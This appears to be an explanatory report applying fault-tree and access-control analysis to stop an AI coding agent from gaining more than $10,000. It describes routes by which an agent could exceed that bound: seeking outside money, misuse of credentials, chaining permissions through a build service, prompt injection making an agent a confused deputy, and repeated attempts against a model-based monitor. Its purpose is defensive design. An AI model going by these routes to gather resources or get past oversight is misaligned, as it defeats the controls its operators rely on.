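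### Conditions that guarantee the bound

The same equation can tell the company what would keep it safe. The analyst takes the complement, which describes the top event not occurring, by changing every event to its opposite, every AND to OR and every OR to AND. With a prime mark for "does not occur", the result is

T′ = M′ + D′ + (P′ + L′)·(N′ + S′)·H′

Multiplied out, this gives six lists of conditions. Engineers call each one a minimal path set, and any one of them guarantees that the top event will not happen, if every condition on it holds for the full 30 days and the tree is complete:

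- M′: the agent never seeks or accepts outside resources.
- D′: somebody always notices and stops it in time.
- P′, N′ and H′: it has no usable credential, no open internet, and nobody hands anything over.
- P′, S′ and H′: it has no usable credential, cannot make $10,000 online, and nobody hands anything over.
- L′, N′ and H′: the spending limit holds, it has no open internet, and nobody hands anything over.
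- L′, S′ and H′: the spending limit holds, it cannot make $10,000 online, and nobody hands anything over.

The safety case has to establish only one list, so the company should choose the one it can best support. M′ is the shortest but requires a trustworthiness argument about everything the agent might do. D′ requires staff who never miss anything. The company gave the agent a cloud key, which rules out both lists with P′. S′ is an inability argument, and the next model version could overturn it. That leaves L′, N′ and H′, two of which are mainly matters of configuration. But L′ must cover every credential the agent can get hold of, not just the one it was given.

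H′ appears in every list except M′ and D′. A company that doesn't want to rely on the agent's good behaviour or on perfect supervision therefore has to guard against people giving the agent money. One way is to require two managers to approve any increase. H then becomes two events joined by AND, and the shortest cut set grows from three events to four, but this helps only if the second manager reviews the request instead of just countersigning it.

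### Industries that forbid single failures

In aviation and nuclear power, designers have to show that no single failure leads to disaster. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires this for large aircraft, and its current guidance is the circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024). A manufacturer must assume that any single element can fail during any flight, "regardless of its probability", and show that the result would not be catastrophic. A catastrophic result involves two or more deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft. The manufacturer must separately show that each catastrophic condition is extremely improbable, on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. A part whose failure alone could bring down an aircraft normally doesn't meet the first requirement, however reliable the part is.

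There is a narrow exception for failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree wouldn't happen, but the manufacturer may not use probabilities to argue that a failure qualifies. The FAA also treats any set of failures as one failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. In the coding agent's case, if the manager who approves budget increases also reads the cost reports, a message that fools this manager causes both H and D. Under the FAA's definition, H and D are then one failure, so {M, D, H} contains two failures instead of three.

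A barrier can also fail long before anyone needs it. Under the older regulations, the agency could certify an aircraft with a hidden failure that would turn one further failure into a catastrophe. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule issued alongside the circular, now limits such pairs. A manufacturer must first show that it cannot practically design the pair out. In the circular's simple example, the hidden failure has a one in a thousand chance of being present, so the other failure must be no more likely than about one in a million per flight hour. For the coding agent, the hidden failure could be a spending limit that an engineer switched off for a test and forgot to restore. From then on, M, D and P are enough to complete the chain {M, D, P, L}. The company can detect this by regularly trying to exceed the limit.

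The nuclear rule is called the single-failure criterion. A single failure is an occurrence that leaves a component unable to perform its safety function, and several failures caused by one occurrence count as one. *10 CFR 50 App A*, the part of the US licensing rules that lists general design criteria for reactors, requires the on-site electric power supplies, including the batteries, to be independent and redundant enough to do their job even after a single failure. NRC staff explained at a briefing that the power and control portion of each safety system has more than one safety group, any one of which can complete the safety function.

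The nuclear test starts from an accident already under way, such as a broken coolant pipe, and adds a failure. This suits an AI agent better than the aviation test. The company would take M as given and ask whether one further failure could cause the top event. The tree passes if an independent person reads the cost reports, because every remaining set then has at least two events, but it fails if one manager fills both roles.

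*Single failure criteria for light water reactor safety-related fluid systems*, a standard for reactor designers, covers both active components, such as pumps, which have to do something, and passive ones, such as pipes, which only have to stay intact. According to the 1981 handbook, active components commonly fail 100 to 1,000 times as often as passive ones. Those figures don't carry over to software, but the distinction is useful. An alert has to fire and somebody has to answer it, whereas a network with no route to the open internet only has to stay as it is.

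The aviation rule assumes that failures are not deliberate, and that assumption does not carry over to AI systems. The FAA circular covers events outside the aircraft, such as lightning and bird strikes, but excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts. Planted instructions are sabotage, and an agent with a goal of its own might also try one barrier after another until it found a weak one. Requiring several failures together is still worthwhile, but it protects less against an adversary than against chance.

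### An early fault tree for AI catastrophe

Fault trees for AI are older than the current interest in safety cases. Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew one for a much larger top event, in which an AI far more intelligent than people in all respects causes a global catastrophe. They considered only systems that reach this level by repeatedly improving their own software or hardware. At the second level, an AND gate joins two events: the AI gains an advantage large enough to dominate the world, and it acts unsafely. Below these are six conditions, all of which must hold:

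- superintelligence through self-improvement is possible;
- people create an AI that can begin the process;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Some of these branch further. People might create the first AI by copying a human brain, which takes three steps (scanning it, translating the scan into a digital model and running the model), or through one of several new designs. The AI's goals can end up unsafe because nobody tries to make them safe, because the theory is wrong, because of a mistake in the implementation, because an adversary interferes, or for some other reason. Barrett and Baum also attach possible interventions to the events they might affect. For example, boards that review risky research could influence whether anyone builds the first AI.

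Every minimal cut set in this tree has at least six events, twice as many as the coding agent's shortest, but that doesn't show the catastrophe is unlikely. The first condition is a fact about the world that is already true or false, so nobody can install a barrier against it. Several of the other events could occur together, since an AI clever enough to escape containment might also be hard to deter.

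Barrett and Baum gave the events no probabilities because many were too uncertain. They were also unsure of some of the logic, and drew gates labelled "AND/OR?" for goal safety because nobody knew whether safeguards built in beforehand would be enough or whether the AI would also need correction as it improved. They suggest working through both versions, perhaps with a probability for each. An analyst who wants the cautious answer can use OR, since an OR gate passes the fault upward in every case where an AND gate would.

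The model also shows how easy it is to confuse an OR gate with an AND gate. Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* if the containment of the finished superintelligence fails, so losing either safeguard is enough. In their next sentence, the AI gains its decisive advantage if it becomes superintelligent *and* nobody contains it, so both safeguards must fail. The second reading fits better because they define containment as any measure that prevents the decisive advantage.

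They deal with unknown causes by adding branches for "other" kinds of AI and "other" failures. The company could likewise add a route O for any way of getting $10,000 that it has not thought of. This would add the cut set {M, D, O} and put the assumption of completeness, which the company has to examine separately, into the tree. Every path set except M′ and D′ would then have to include O′, a condition that no spending limit or network setting can secure.

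## Entering the granted permissions

In the tree so far, P, the event that the agent can use a spending credential, may or may not happen. The company already knows that it will, because it gave the agent a working cloud key for renting test machines. Handing over the key was not a mistake, but it gave the agent half of what the credential route requires.

The agent holds the key throughout the deployment, so the analyst should enter P as a house event and set it to true. A permission that works as designed is not a failure, so it has no failure probability. If the analyst instead used the rate at which companies leak credentials as the probability of P, and that rate were 5%, this route would look twenty times less likely than it is.

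### The "no miracles" rule

In the NRC's handbook, Vesely and colleagues tell the analyst to assume that a part works normally when its normal working passes a fault along. Relying on an unexpected breakdown to stop the fault would be relying on a miracle. In one of their examples, part of a drawbridge flips up without warning because the attendant gave the command at the wrong time. The bridge is working normally, so the analyst can't assume that its motor would jam at that moment.

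Similarly, if the cloud provider turned down one in ten of the coding agent's rental requests during testing because machines were scarce, the analyst shouldn't assume that the shortage will stop a tenth of the agent's attempts to rent more. The agent can ask again, and the provider may have plenty of machines next week.

If a part that is working normally blocks the fault, the tree must include whatever defeats that part. The $500 limit normally stops the agent's spending, so L, the event that the limit is absent or fails, stays in the tree, joined to P by an AND gate. The company can sensibly estimate a probability for L because a limit can fail.

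The rule also applies to S, the event that the agent can earn or take $10,000 online. An agent that earns the money by freelance programming is using the skill the company wanted it for. The analyst should therefore assume S is true unless tests support an inability argument.

### Setting house events and pruning the tree

The handbook draws these inputs as small houses and reserves the symbol for events people expect in normal operation, such as a system's move from one phase to the next. A related symbol, the INHIBIT gate, shows a single cause that has its effect only if a condition holds. The handbook's example is a chemical reaction that finishes only if a catalyst is present, although the catalyst isn't one of the ingredients. A permission is a similar condition, since the agent can't overspend on the company's cloud account without a key, even though the key doesn't cause the overspending.

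Once the analyst has set the house events, software can prune the tree. Smith, Wood and colleagues (2006), in *Systems Analysis Programs for Hands-On Integrated Reliability Evaluations (SAPHIRE) Technical Reference*, describe how this works in SAPHIRE, a program that the Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC. The analyst can set any event to true, false or "ignore". The program then goes through the tree from the top gate down and changes each gate according to its inputs:

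| Gate | An input is true | An input is false | An input is "ignore" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Remove the input | The whole gate becomes false | Remove the input |
| OR | The whole gate becomes true | Remove the input | Remove the input |

When a gate becomes true or false, that value is an input to the gate above, so one setting can affect every level of the tree. The program displays a message that the top event has occurred if the top gate becomes true, or that it cannot occur if the gate becomes false.

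The "ignore" setting needs care because it has the same effect as true under an AND gate and false under an OR gate. If the company ignored L, it would cautiously assume that the spending limit was gone, but if it ignored H, the event that a person hands over the resources, it would remove that route from the tree.

Smith and colleagues also point out that a house event changes the tree's logic, so the program has to find the cut sets again. Entering P as a basic event with a probability of 1 would leave the old cut sets in place, and {M, D, P, L} would still seem to need four events, although the company has already supplied P.

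To set an event to false, the company has to show that something outside the agent will prevent it for the full 30 days. If the company isn't sure, it should leave the event in the tree as a basic event. Withholding a permission isn't enough to make P false, since P covers any credential the agent can use, including one that somebody left in the code. Similarly, if the test machine can reach the open internet, N is true even if the agent's instructions forbid using it. M covers whether the agent obeys.

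SAPHIRE also saves work by setting events to false when their probability falls below a cutoff chosen by the analyst. This shortcut is reasonable for pumps and valves, but riskier for an agent that may keep looking for an opening and could find one the analyst had dismissed as improbable.

### Three configurations of the coding agent

The analyst can now compare several sets of permissions before the company grants any of them. The equation for the full tree is

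T = M·D·(P·L + N·S + H)

Suppose the company gives the agent no key and no open internet connection, and has confirmed that no other credential is available to it. P and N are then false. Each is an input to an AND gate, so both of those gates become false, and the OR gate above drops them. Only the route through a person remains:

T = M·D·H

The agent can exceed the bound only if it seeks or accepts outside resources, somebody hands them over and nobody stops it in time.

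The company actually plans to give the agent a key with a $500 limit and still no open internet. P is now true, so its AND gate drops it and keeps L, while the internet route disappears as before:

T = M·D·(L + H)

The cut sets are {M, D, L} and {M, D, H}. The credential route now needs three events instead of four, although the spending limit is as reliable as before.

If the key has no limit, L is true as well. Nothing is left under its AND gate, which becomes true, and this makes the OR gate above it true. The top gate drops that input, leaving

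T = M·D

The cut set {M, D} replaces all the others. The company may still block the internet and require two managers to approve any budget increase, but neither precaution helps, because the agent no longer needs internet access or a budget increase. A limit set too high has the same effect. If the limit were $12,000 and the company had allotted only $500 of it, the agent could gain $11,500.

Even {M, D} makes this configuration look safer than it is. Money counts toward the top event as soon as the agent can use it, so an agent with an unlimited key exceeds the bound on receiving it. M is then true because the agent has accepted the extra money, and D is true because nobody had time to stop it. M and D remain real barriers only if the company counts what the agent spends through the key rather than what it could spend.

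An open internet connection can do as much damage to the tree as an unlimited key. If the agent has no key but can reach the open internet, the equation becomes

T = M·D·(S + H)

The company can rely on S as a barrier as long as it has evidence that the agent can't make $10,000 online in 30 days. Once it assumes that the agent can make that much, S is true and the tree again shrinks to {M, D}. A more capable version of the model can bring this about even if nobody at the company changes a permission.

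| Configuration | House events | Minimal cut sets |
|---|---|---|
| No key, no open internet | P and N false | {M, D, H} |
| Limited key, no open internet | P true, N false | {M, D, L}, {M, D, H} |
| Unlimited key, no open internet | P and L true, N false | {M, D} |
| No key, open internet, ability uncertain | P false, N true | {M, D, S}, {M, D, H} |
| No key, open internet, ability assumed | P false, N and S true | {M, D} |

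### Deciding what to grant

The safest of these configurations has an obvious drawback. Without some way to rent machines, the coding agent can't run its tests.

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, offer a framework for deciding what to grant. It covers an AI system's affordances, permissions and deployment context. They would ideally have started from what a system can do and tends to do, but they found no agreement on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, which skills make up each capability, or how much of each is dangerous. People can decide a system's affordances, permissions and deployment context without settling those questions. The deployment context combines the intended use with the environment. For example, a system that transliterates old documents for an army carries a different risk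 from one that helps the same army choose targets.

Affordances and permissions are closely linked. A system might be able to read posts on a social media site but have no permission to publish any. It might also have permission to publish but no access to the site, so the permission has no effect until somebody provides access. An analyst can enter access and permission as two house events under one AND gate, provided that a technical control enforces the permission.

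Stix and colleagues advise anyone deploying a system to ask first whether the context is high-stakes. They call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could have severe effects and could spread because of complexity or a lack of time to respond. Their initial list includes critical infrastructure, the military and AI research itself. They would reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits. In every context, they recommend studying how a failure could spread to connected systems, for example by using red teams.

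For each affordance, Stix and colleagues would ask whether the task needs it, list every action it makes possible, and use permissions to block as many of the dangerous actions as feasible. Permissions should follow the principle of least privilege, which allows a system only what its task requires. The people granting a permission should also weigh how much human oversight it removes. For instance, an agent permitted to run any code on a machine can do so without its overseer knowing. Stix and colleagues would repeat the whole review at set intervals and whenever the risk changes.

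The coding agent needs test machines but may not need a cloud key. With a general key, it could also rent processors for copies of itself or host a website. The company could keep the key and put a small service between the agent and the cloud provider. The service would rent only one cheap type of machine, at most two at a time. At an illustrative 10 cents an hour each, two machines running for all 30 days would cost $144. This ceiling would hold even if the billing data stopped arriving, which could disable both the spending limit and the alert.

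Stix and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in their framework that they expect to matter more over time. Restrictions make a system less useful, so economic and strategic pressure to relax them will grow as systems improve. More advanced systems may also persuade or compel people to grant them more permissions, or get around the restrictions. They therefore expect the framework to help now and in the near future, but doubt that it will be enough in the longer run.

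The company can prepare for economic pressure more easily than for persuasion. If managers want to raise the key's limit because the agent has done good work, the analyst can change the house events and solve the tree again before they decide. But an employee persuaded by a plausible message may change the agent's permissions during the deployment, and the analyst may never hear of it. So the company also needs to restrict who can change permissions, and to record each change.

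### Permissions that change during use

Many agents request permission as they work. OpenAI's help page on app permissions lists the answers a user may be able to give when ChatGPT requests permission to act through a connected app. They include denying the request, allowing it once, allowing low-risk actions and always allowing supported actions.

These answers affect a fault tree differently. If the user allows each action once, somebody has to approve every step, so the tree needs a basic event for a mistaken approval. If the user chooses "always allow", that one decision makes the permission true for every later action it covers. If the user allows low-risk actions, later ones go ahead through the same account, while riskier ones may need confirmation. The tree then needs an event for a risky action that a person or program has wrongly classed as low-risk.

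OpenAI doesn't offer "always allow" to members of managed workspaces, nor does it offer it for connections that are available automatically or actions that need an additional safety review. A saved approval also doesn't override restrictions set by the workspace or the provider of the connected service. Such restrictions are valuable in a fault tree because they still apply after the user has agreed.

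Standing consent can be much broader than the person giving it intends. Suppose a manager at the hypothetical company tires of approving small budget increases and lets the agent take up to $500 at a time without asking. Twenty-one increases come to $10,500, which is over the bound. H becomes a house event set to true, and the tree shrinks to {M, D}. The manager could avoid this by limiting the total, for example to $2,000 over the 30 days. Going back to individual approvals would also help, but less so if the manager stops reading the requests after a run of sensible ones.

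Users can also delegate their own access to an agent. According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper*, each user has to link an account explicitly before using a custom app, even after an administrator has added the app to the workspace, so two people have to act before the agent can use it. The agent's access depends on whose account is linked. A junior programmer's account might have no budget, while a finance director's might be able to release $200,000. If both may connect the same agent, the analyst has to draw a tree for each or assume the finance director's access throughout.

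Every change of permission also creates a new system to analyse. Vesely and colleagues make this point with a four-engine aircraft, which can become any of six different systems when two engines fail, depending on which two. An agent with ten permissions that can each be on or off has 1,024 possible configurations.

An analyst can handle changes by dividing the deployment into phases and solving the tree for each. SAPHIRE helps by letting the analyst save a group of house-event settings and attach it to a tree. In one example from Smith and colleagues, a house event is true or false in different accident sequences depending on whether a reactor regains outside power. But resources carry over between phases. An agent could gain $6,000 before a change and another $6,000 afterward, exceeding the $10,000 bound in total while staying below it in each phase.

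A simpler method is to set to true every permission that anyone might grant during the 30 days. In a tree made only of AND and OR gates, changing an input from false to true can never prevent the top event. If the bound holds with all of these permissions granted, it therefore holds with any subset of them, and the analyst solves one tree instead of 1,024. The method may be too cautious to be useful, because a single unlimited key that somebody might issue is enough to reduce the tree to {M, D}.

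### Agents that can make purchases

Private users now make similar decisions about their own money. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month, after limiting them to a plan costing $100. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on the accounts and services the user connects. They can also keep working after the user closes the chat. Keverenge (2026) adds in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that OpenAI gives each Dot a browser and a computer in the cloud, and that a Dot can work with over 4,000 apps. Parvez (2026) reports in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* that Dots and Meta's rival agent, Muse, can access a user's emails, logins and calendar.

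The wider release suggests how quickly economic pressure can spread permissions. OpenAI had described the agents' abilities as "compute-heavy", and an executive had said that bringing them to more people would require a breakthrough in efficiency. Forlini reports that OpenAI now says one of its newer models costs about a seventh as much on harder everyday tasks as the model it had used before. Cheaper agents give more people a reason to connect their accounts.

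Suppose a user gives a Dot a payment card with a spending cap and wants to rule out the same top event, a gain of more than $10,000 in 30 days. The Dot has a credential and an internet connection, so P and N are both true:

T = M·D·(L + S + H)

There are three cut sets of three events each, one more than for the coding agent with its limited key. D may also be more likely, since the agent can work while its owner is asleep, and many people check their card statements only once a month.

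Dots ask for approval before sensitive actions, which adds a barrier to the card route. Let A be the event that a purchase goes through without the user's approval, so that {M, D, L} becomes {M, D, L, A}. How much the barrier helps depends on what enforces the approval. OpenAI trained Operator, an earlier agent that used a web browser, to ask for confirmation before critical actions, and the *Operator System Card* lists these prompts among the safeguards. Stix and colleagues cite a case in which a user told Operator only to find the cheapest option, but it bought the item without asking.

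If the approval prompt depends on the model's training, M and A can have a common cause. According to the system card, malicious instructions on a website can mislead the agent. An instruction that causes it to buy something could also cause it not to ask for approval. A is a separate event only if the payment service blocks purchases the user hasn't approved.

Some limits on agents' access to money are outside the model. When OpenAI let users connect their bank accounts to ChatGPT in May 2026, it made the access read-only, so the chatbot can analyse balances, transactions and debts but cannot move money (Quartz, 2026). The affordance covers more than 12,000 financial institutions, but the permission is limited to reading, so P is false for this connection taken alone.

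Card payments give an agent more freedom. In September 2025, OpenAI launched a shopping feature called Instant Checkout, which used a payment protocol it had developed with the payments company Stripe (Fortune, 2025). The feature made errors, few merchants adopted it, and OpenAI retired it in March 2026. In June, OpenAI and Visa announced a replacement that would let users link their Visa cards to ChatGPT. According to Fortune (2026), Visa's earlier attempts at purchases by agents had worked only with a single retailer or a small group of enrolled merchants, and the new arrangement would make it easier for merchants to accept these purchases. The small number of merchants had limited what an agent could buy, even if nobody intended it as a safety measure.

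The plans did include deliberate limits. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) says users would be able to set spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements. Visa would handle fraud detection, chargebacks and refunds. In the tree, a working cap prevents L and an enforced approval requirement prevents A. Merchant restrictions could stop an agent from buying computing power with the money. Chargebacks may recover the user's money, but only after the agent has controlled it, which is too late to prevent the top event.

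The analyst can rely on a cap only if it limits total spending, not just each purchase, and is well below the bound. If users have to switch it on, L is true until they do. The cap covers only the linked card. An agent with a login to a shopping site may find another card stored there, and the tree then needs a limit on that card too.

OpenAI and Visa expect that the same system could eventually let coding agents buy computing power. The hypothetical company could then replace its cloud key with a capped card, and the cap would no longer depend on the cloud provider's billing data. But many cloud providers charge after the customer has used the machines. An agent could run up a bill of $12,000 before Visa declined the payment, so the company would still need a limit at the cloud provider. It would also have to keep the agent away from the page where the card's cap is set, since an agent with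 a browser and the right login could raise it.

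## Working out everything the permissions can reach

One entry in a list of permissions can cover far more than the task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant asked to summarise the open issues in one repository, the store that holds a project's code. The task needs two read-only tools. But if the programmer has connected the assistant to GitHub with an older, broad type of access token, it can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the programmer can open.

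The hypothetical company has the same difficulty. It gave its coding agent one cloud key, but its chosen defence requires a working limit on every spending credential the agent can reach.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) helped establish least privilege as a principle of computer security. Its glossary defines a program's domain as the objects the program can currently access directly. A program with a small domain can still reach many other objects indirectly or at a later time.

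### Whether a right can leak

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied whether a computer could work out in advance who might gain access to what. They describe a system by its access matrix, a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might access. In their example, a process called Sam creates two files, then lets a process called Joe run one and read the other:

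| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

Commands change the table, and each command has conditions and a list of changes, for example "if Sam owns the file, add the right to read it to Joe's row". The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could give a right to someone who should not have it. Joe can't write to Data now, but Sam could grant him that right with one command, so the file is safe from Joe only if Sam can be trusted not to grant it.

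Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every possible system. Rothstein's lecture slides, *The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result* (2005), outline the proof, which makes a protection system imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a row in the matrix, each symbol becomes a right, and the commands follow the machine's instructions. A chosen right then leaks exactly when the machine reaches a chosen state, and mathematicians already knew that no general method can predict that.

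The company may still be able to get an answer about its own system. An endless tape requires commands that keep adding rows. If the programs, files and rights are fixed, the table has a finite number of states, and a computer could in principle check them all. Harrison and colleagues also found an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change, though they considered such systems "not terribly realistic". Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in a proof about that class.

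### A model with a quick answer

Also in 1976, Jones, Lipton and Snyder, in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, analysed one specific model that is simple enough to solve. They were responding to stories of people breaking supposedly secure systems within hours. They point out that simple protection rules can interact in very complex ways, and that informal arguments overlook some of these interactions.

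Their model, called take-grant, is a graph. Programs and files are points, and a labelled arrow from one point to another is a right. Four rules can change the graph:

- Take: if X has the take right over Y, X can copy any right that Y holds.
- Grant: if X has the grant right over Y, X can give Y any right that X holds.
- Create: X can add a new point and hold any rights over it.
- Remove: X can give up rights it holds over another point.

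The time needed to decide whether a right can leak grows only linearly with the size of the graph, even though programs may create any number of new points. *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, describes later models used to explore the boundary between this result and the negative one.

A small graph shows why informal arguments fail. Suppose a backup service has the take right over the coding agent, because it copies the agent's files, and can also use a valuable cloud key. The only arrow between the two runs from the service to the agent, so it seems that only the service could gain anything. But the agent can get the key in four steps:

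1. The agent creates a folder and holds take and grant rights over it.
2. The service takes the grant right over the folder from the agent.
3. The service grants the folder the right to use the key.
4. The agent takes that right from the folder.

In practice, the service has copied the key into a folder that the agent set up. If every point in the graph is an active program and all of them cooperate, the agent can gain the key whenever an unbroken chain of take and grant arrows connects it to a program that has the key, whichever way each arrow points.

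### Programs that lend their authority

Someone might trick the backup service into handing over the key. A confused deputy is a program that someone else induces to use its authority on their behalf. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) explains why AI agents bring this problem back. The user who requests a task, the model that chooses an action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that carries out the request may all be separate. The service receives a valid credential but may be unable to tell who wanted the action.

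An outsider can turn an agent into a confused deputy by planting instructions in something the agent reads. The agent then acts for the outsider with its user's authority. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a reported attack in which a malicious instruction in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them.

The agent can also act through another program. Suppose the company has a build service that turns the code into a working product every night. The service uses its own credentials to run whatever build script is in the repository. An agent that can edit the script can make the service do things the agent has no permission to do itself.

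One remedy is for the deputy to act only with the requester's authority. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary describes a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access a particular object. If the build service could use only the tickets that came with each script, a script from the agent could do no more than the agent itself could.

### Tracing the coding agent's reach

The analyst can compute reach by starting with what the company granted, adding everything those permissions lead to, and repeating until nothing new appears. Some steps need two things at once, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. The analyst adds the result of such a step only when the agent has both. In this illustrative trace, the agent starts with the right to edit code and its own cloud key:

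| Round | What the agent can newly reach | How |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The code; a key limited to $500 a month | The company granted both |
| 1 | Commands on the build service | The service runs the build script in the code |
| 2 | The company's store of passwords and keys | The build service has a credential that opens it |
| 3 | Another team's key, with $40,000 left to spend; the login for the billing site | Both are in the store |
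| 4 | Nothing | The billing site also requires a code from the finance director's phone |

The process has to end because each round except the last adds something from a finite list. The agent started with a $500 key and can reach one worth 80 times as much, even though the company had a sensible reason for each permission. Breaking any link in the chain would put the second key out of the agent's reach. The easiest link to break is probably the one in round 2, where the company could give the build service a credential that opens only the secrets it needs.

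The analyst should trace credentials and network routes rather than the agent's list of tools, because that list can change. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) studies OpenClaw and similar agents, which can install extra skills from a marketplace or rewrite their own code. If the software around the agent works as designed, a new tool extends the agent's reach only if it brings a new credential or route.

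### Attack graphs and policy proofs

An attack graph is built without the assumption that software works as designed. Parisel (2026) recounts in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik used such graphs to find the paths open to an attacker through a network's configuration and known flaws, and that Sheyner and colleagues generated the graphs automatically. Each step in a path has preconditions and a result. For example, an attacker who can connect to a server with a certain flaw might gain full control of it. Computing reach works as before, with these steps added to the list.

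Other tools examine the written policy. A cloud customer writes rules that determine which requests the provider allows. Tests can try only some of the possible requests, whereas a proof covers all of them. A program turns the rules into a logical formula, adds a description of the request that should never succeed, and searches for any request that satisfies both. Suppose the company has two rules:

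- The coding agent may start any machine labelled "test".
- Any program in the engineering department may start a small machine.

The company wants to be sure that the agent can never start a large machine. The search finds a counterexample, a large machine labelled "test". The company then restricts the first rule to small machines. Both rules now require a small machine, so no request for a large one can satisfy either. The search finds no counterexample, which proves that the rules never let the agent start a large machine. Parisel mentions Margrave, a research tool that verifies access-control policies and analyses the effects of changing them. The company could use a tool like this before each change to the agent's permissions.

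| Method | What it can guarantee | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Access matrix | An answer for some systems, though no method works for all | That the listed commands are the only ways to change rights |
| Take-grant graph | Whether a right can ever reach a given program | That real permissions follow the four rules |
| Attack graph | That the listed steps form no path to the target | That the list of flaws is complete |
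| Policy proof | That no request of a given kind satisfies the rules | That the provider enforces the rules as written and nobody changes them |

A policy proof covers one request at a time. If an allowed request lets the agent edit the policy, the proof doesn't apply to the edited policy, so the company must also show that nothing the agent can reach lets it make such a change.

The attack graph includes only known flaws in the software that enforces the permissions, and the other methods assume that this software has none. Saltzer and Schroeder warn, in a passage reproduced in *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, that even systems designed for security have flaws that "provide paths that circumvent the intended access constraints". Pirch and colleagues report that more than 100 vulnerabilities, five of them critical, were recorded in OpenClaw in the roughly six months after its release in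 November 2025. An attack graph drawn in OpenClaw's first week would have lacked nearly all of them.

When tracing what the permissions can reach, the analyst should treat a step as open if only an AI model guards it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a monitor correctly refuses access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. If attempts were independent, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The model's refusals may make the step less likely, but they don't rule it out.

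### Permissions that are risky together

The path through the build service needed no software flaw, and the company had authorised every step. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls this "semantic privilege escalation", in which an agent makes a series of authorised calls whose combined effect goes beyond what anyone intended to authorise. A system that checks each call separately can't detect it.

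Parisel extends the analysis to groups of agents. In this theory, one agent may be able to influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel treats every message link as two-way, because an agent that delegates a task also reads the reply. An agent's "effective autonomy" consists of its own permitted actions and those of every agent it could influence, directly or through others.

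Parisel's worked example includes two agents in an invented company. One requests the release of a resource and writes the evidence for the review, and the other reads that evidence and decides. The first can't approve its own request, and the second gains nothing by approving it, so a reviewer who looked at each agent separately might see no problem. But together, their permissions let the first agent influence the decision about its own request. The same could happen at the hypothetical company if the coding agent wrote the usage reports that a second agent used to approve budgets.

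The theory keeps only links that score above a threshold. The score depends on how far apart the two agents' permissions are in the company's structure:

score = sensitivity × 2^−(2d + 1)

Here d is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and sensitivity runs from 1 to 2. The link from the requesting agent to the deciding agent spans Finance and Engineering, so d is 1 and the score is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.219, which exactly meets the chosen threshold. The link back stays within one part of Finance, so d is 3 and the score is 1.75 × 1/128, or about 0.014. The theory drops this link because its score is below the threshold. Dropping it suits a reviewer looking for influence across departments, but would be a mistake for a resource bound, because $10,000 counts the same whichever department it comes from. The company should set the threshold to zero, which keeps every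 link. The result will be cautious, since Parisel's links show where influence is possible, whether or not it occurs.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) proposes drawing a graph while the agents run. In its example, a user asks one agent to read a new text message, which adds two points joined by an arrow. If that agent contacts a second agent that manages system settings, the graph gains another point and arrow. A monitor then has a record that a request to read a message has led to the agent that controls the settings. The system clears the graph and the agents' working context after each round, so the company would need a longer record to detect steps spread over several days.

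### Fitting permissions to each task

An agent's reach would be smaller if it held only the permissions for its current task, but that task keeps changing. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a developer who asks an agent to comment on an issue and then to summarise it. The first request needs permission to write in one comment box, and the second needs only permission to read.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested whether software could use a description of a task to choose its permissions. The dataset has 600 tasks for an invented company with six departments, and each task is labelled with the permissions it needs, out of a possible 15. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. Each permission counts for one, two or three points according to its risk, for a total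 of 31 points across all 15.

Limiting each department to the permissions its work might require removed 27.9% of the points. Adding the model's choices raised this to 84.4%. But that figure includes permissions that the tasks needed, and 23% of the test tasks lost at least one of those. Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that real use would require fewer than 10% of tasks to lose a needed permission and precision, the share of granted permissions that were needed, to be at least 0.90. No version of the model met both conditions.

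Noyan also tried banning dangerous pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and sending web requests. The bans gave no extra benefit when the model was working. With the model bypassed, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the points in three departments, but also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one permission from the banned pair. Noyan therefore suggests enforcing each ban when the agent tries to use the second permission.

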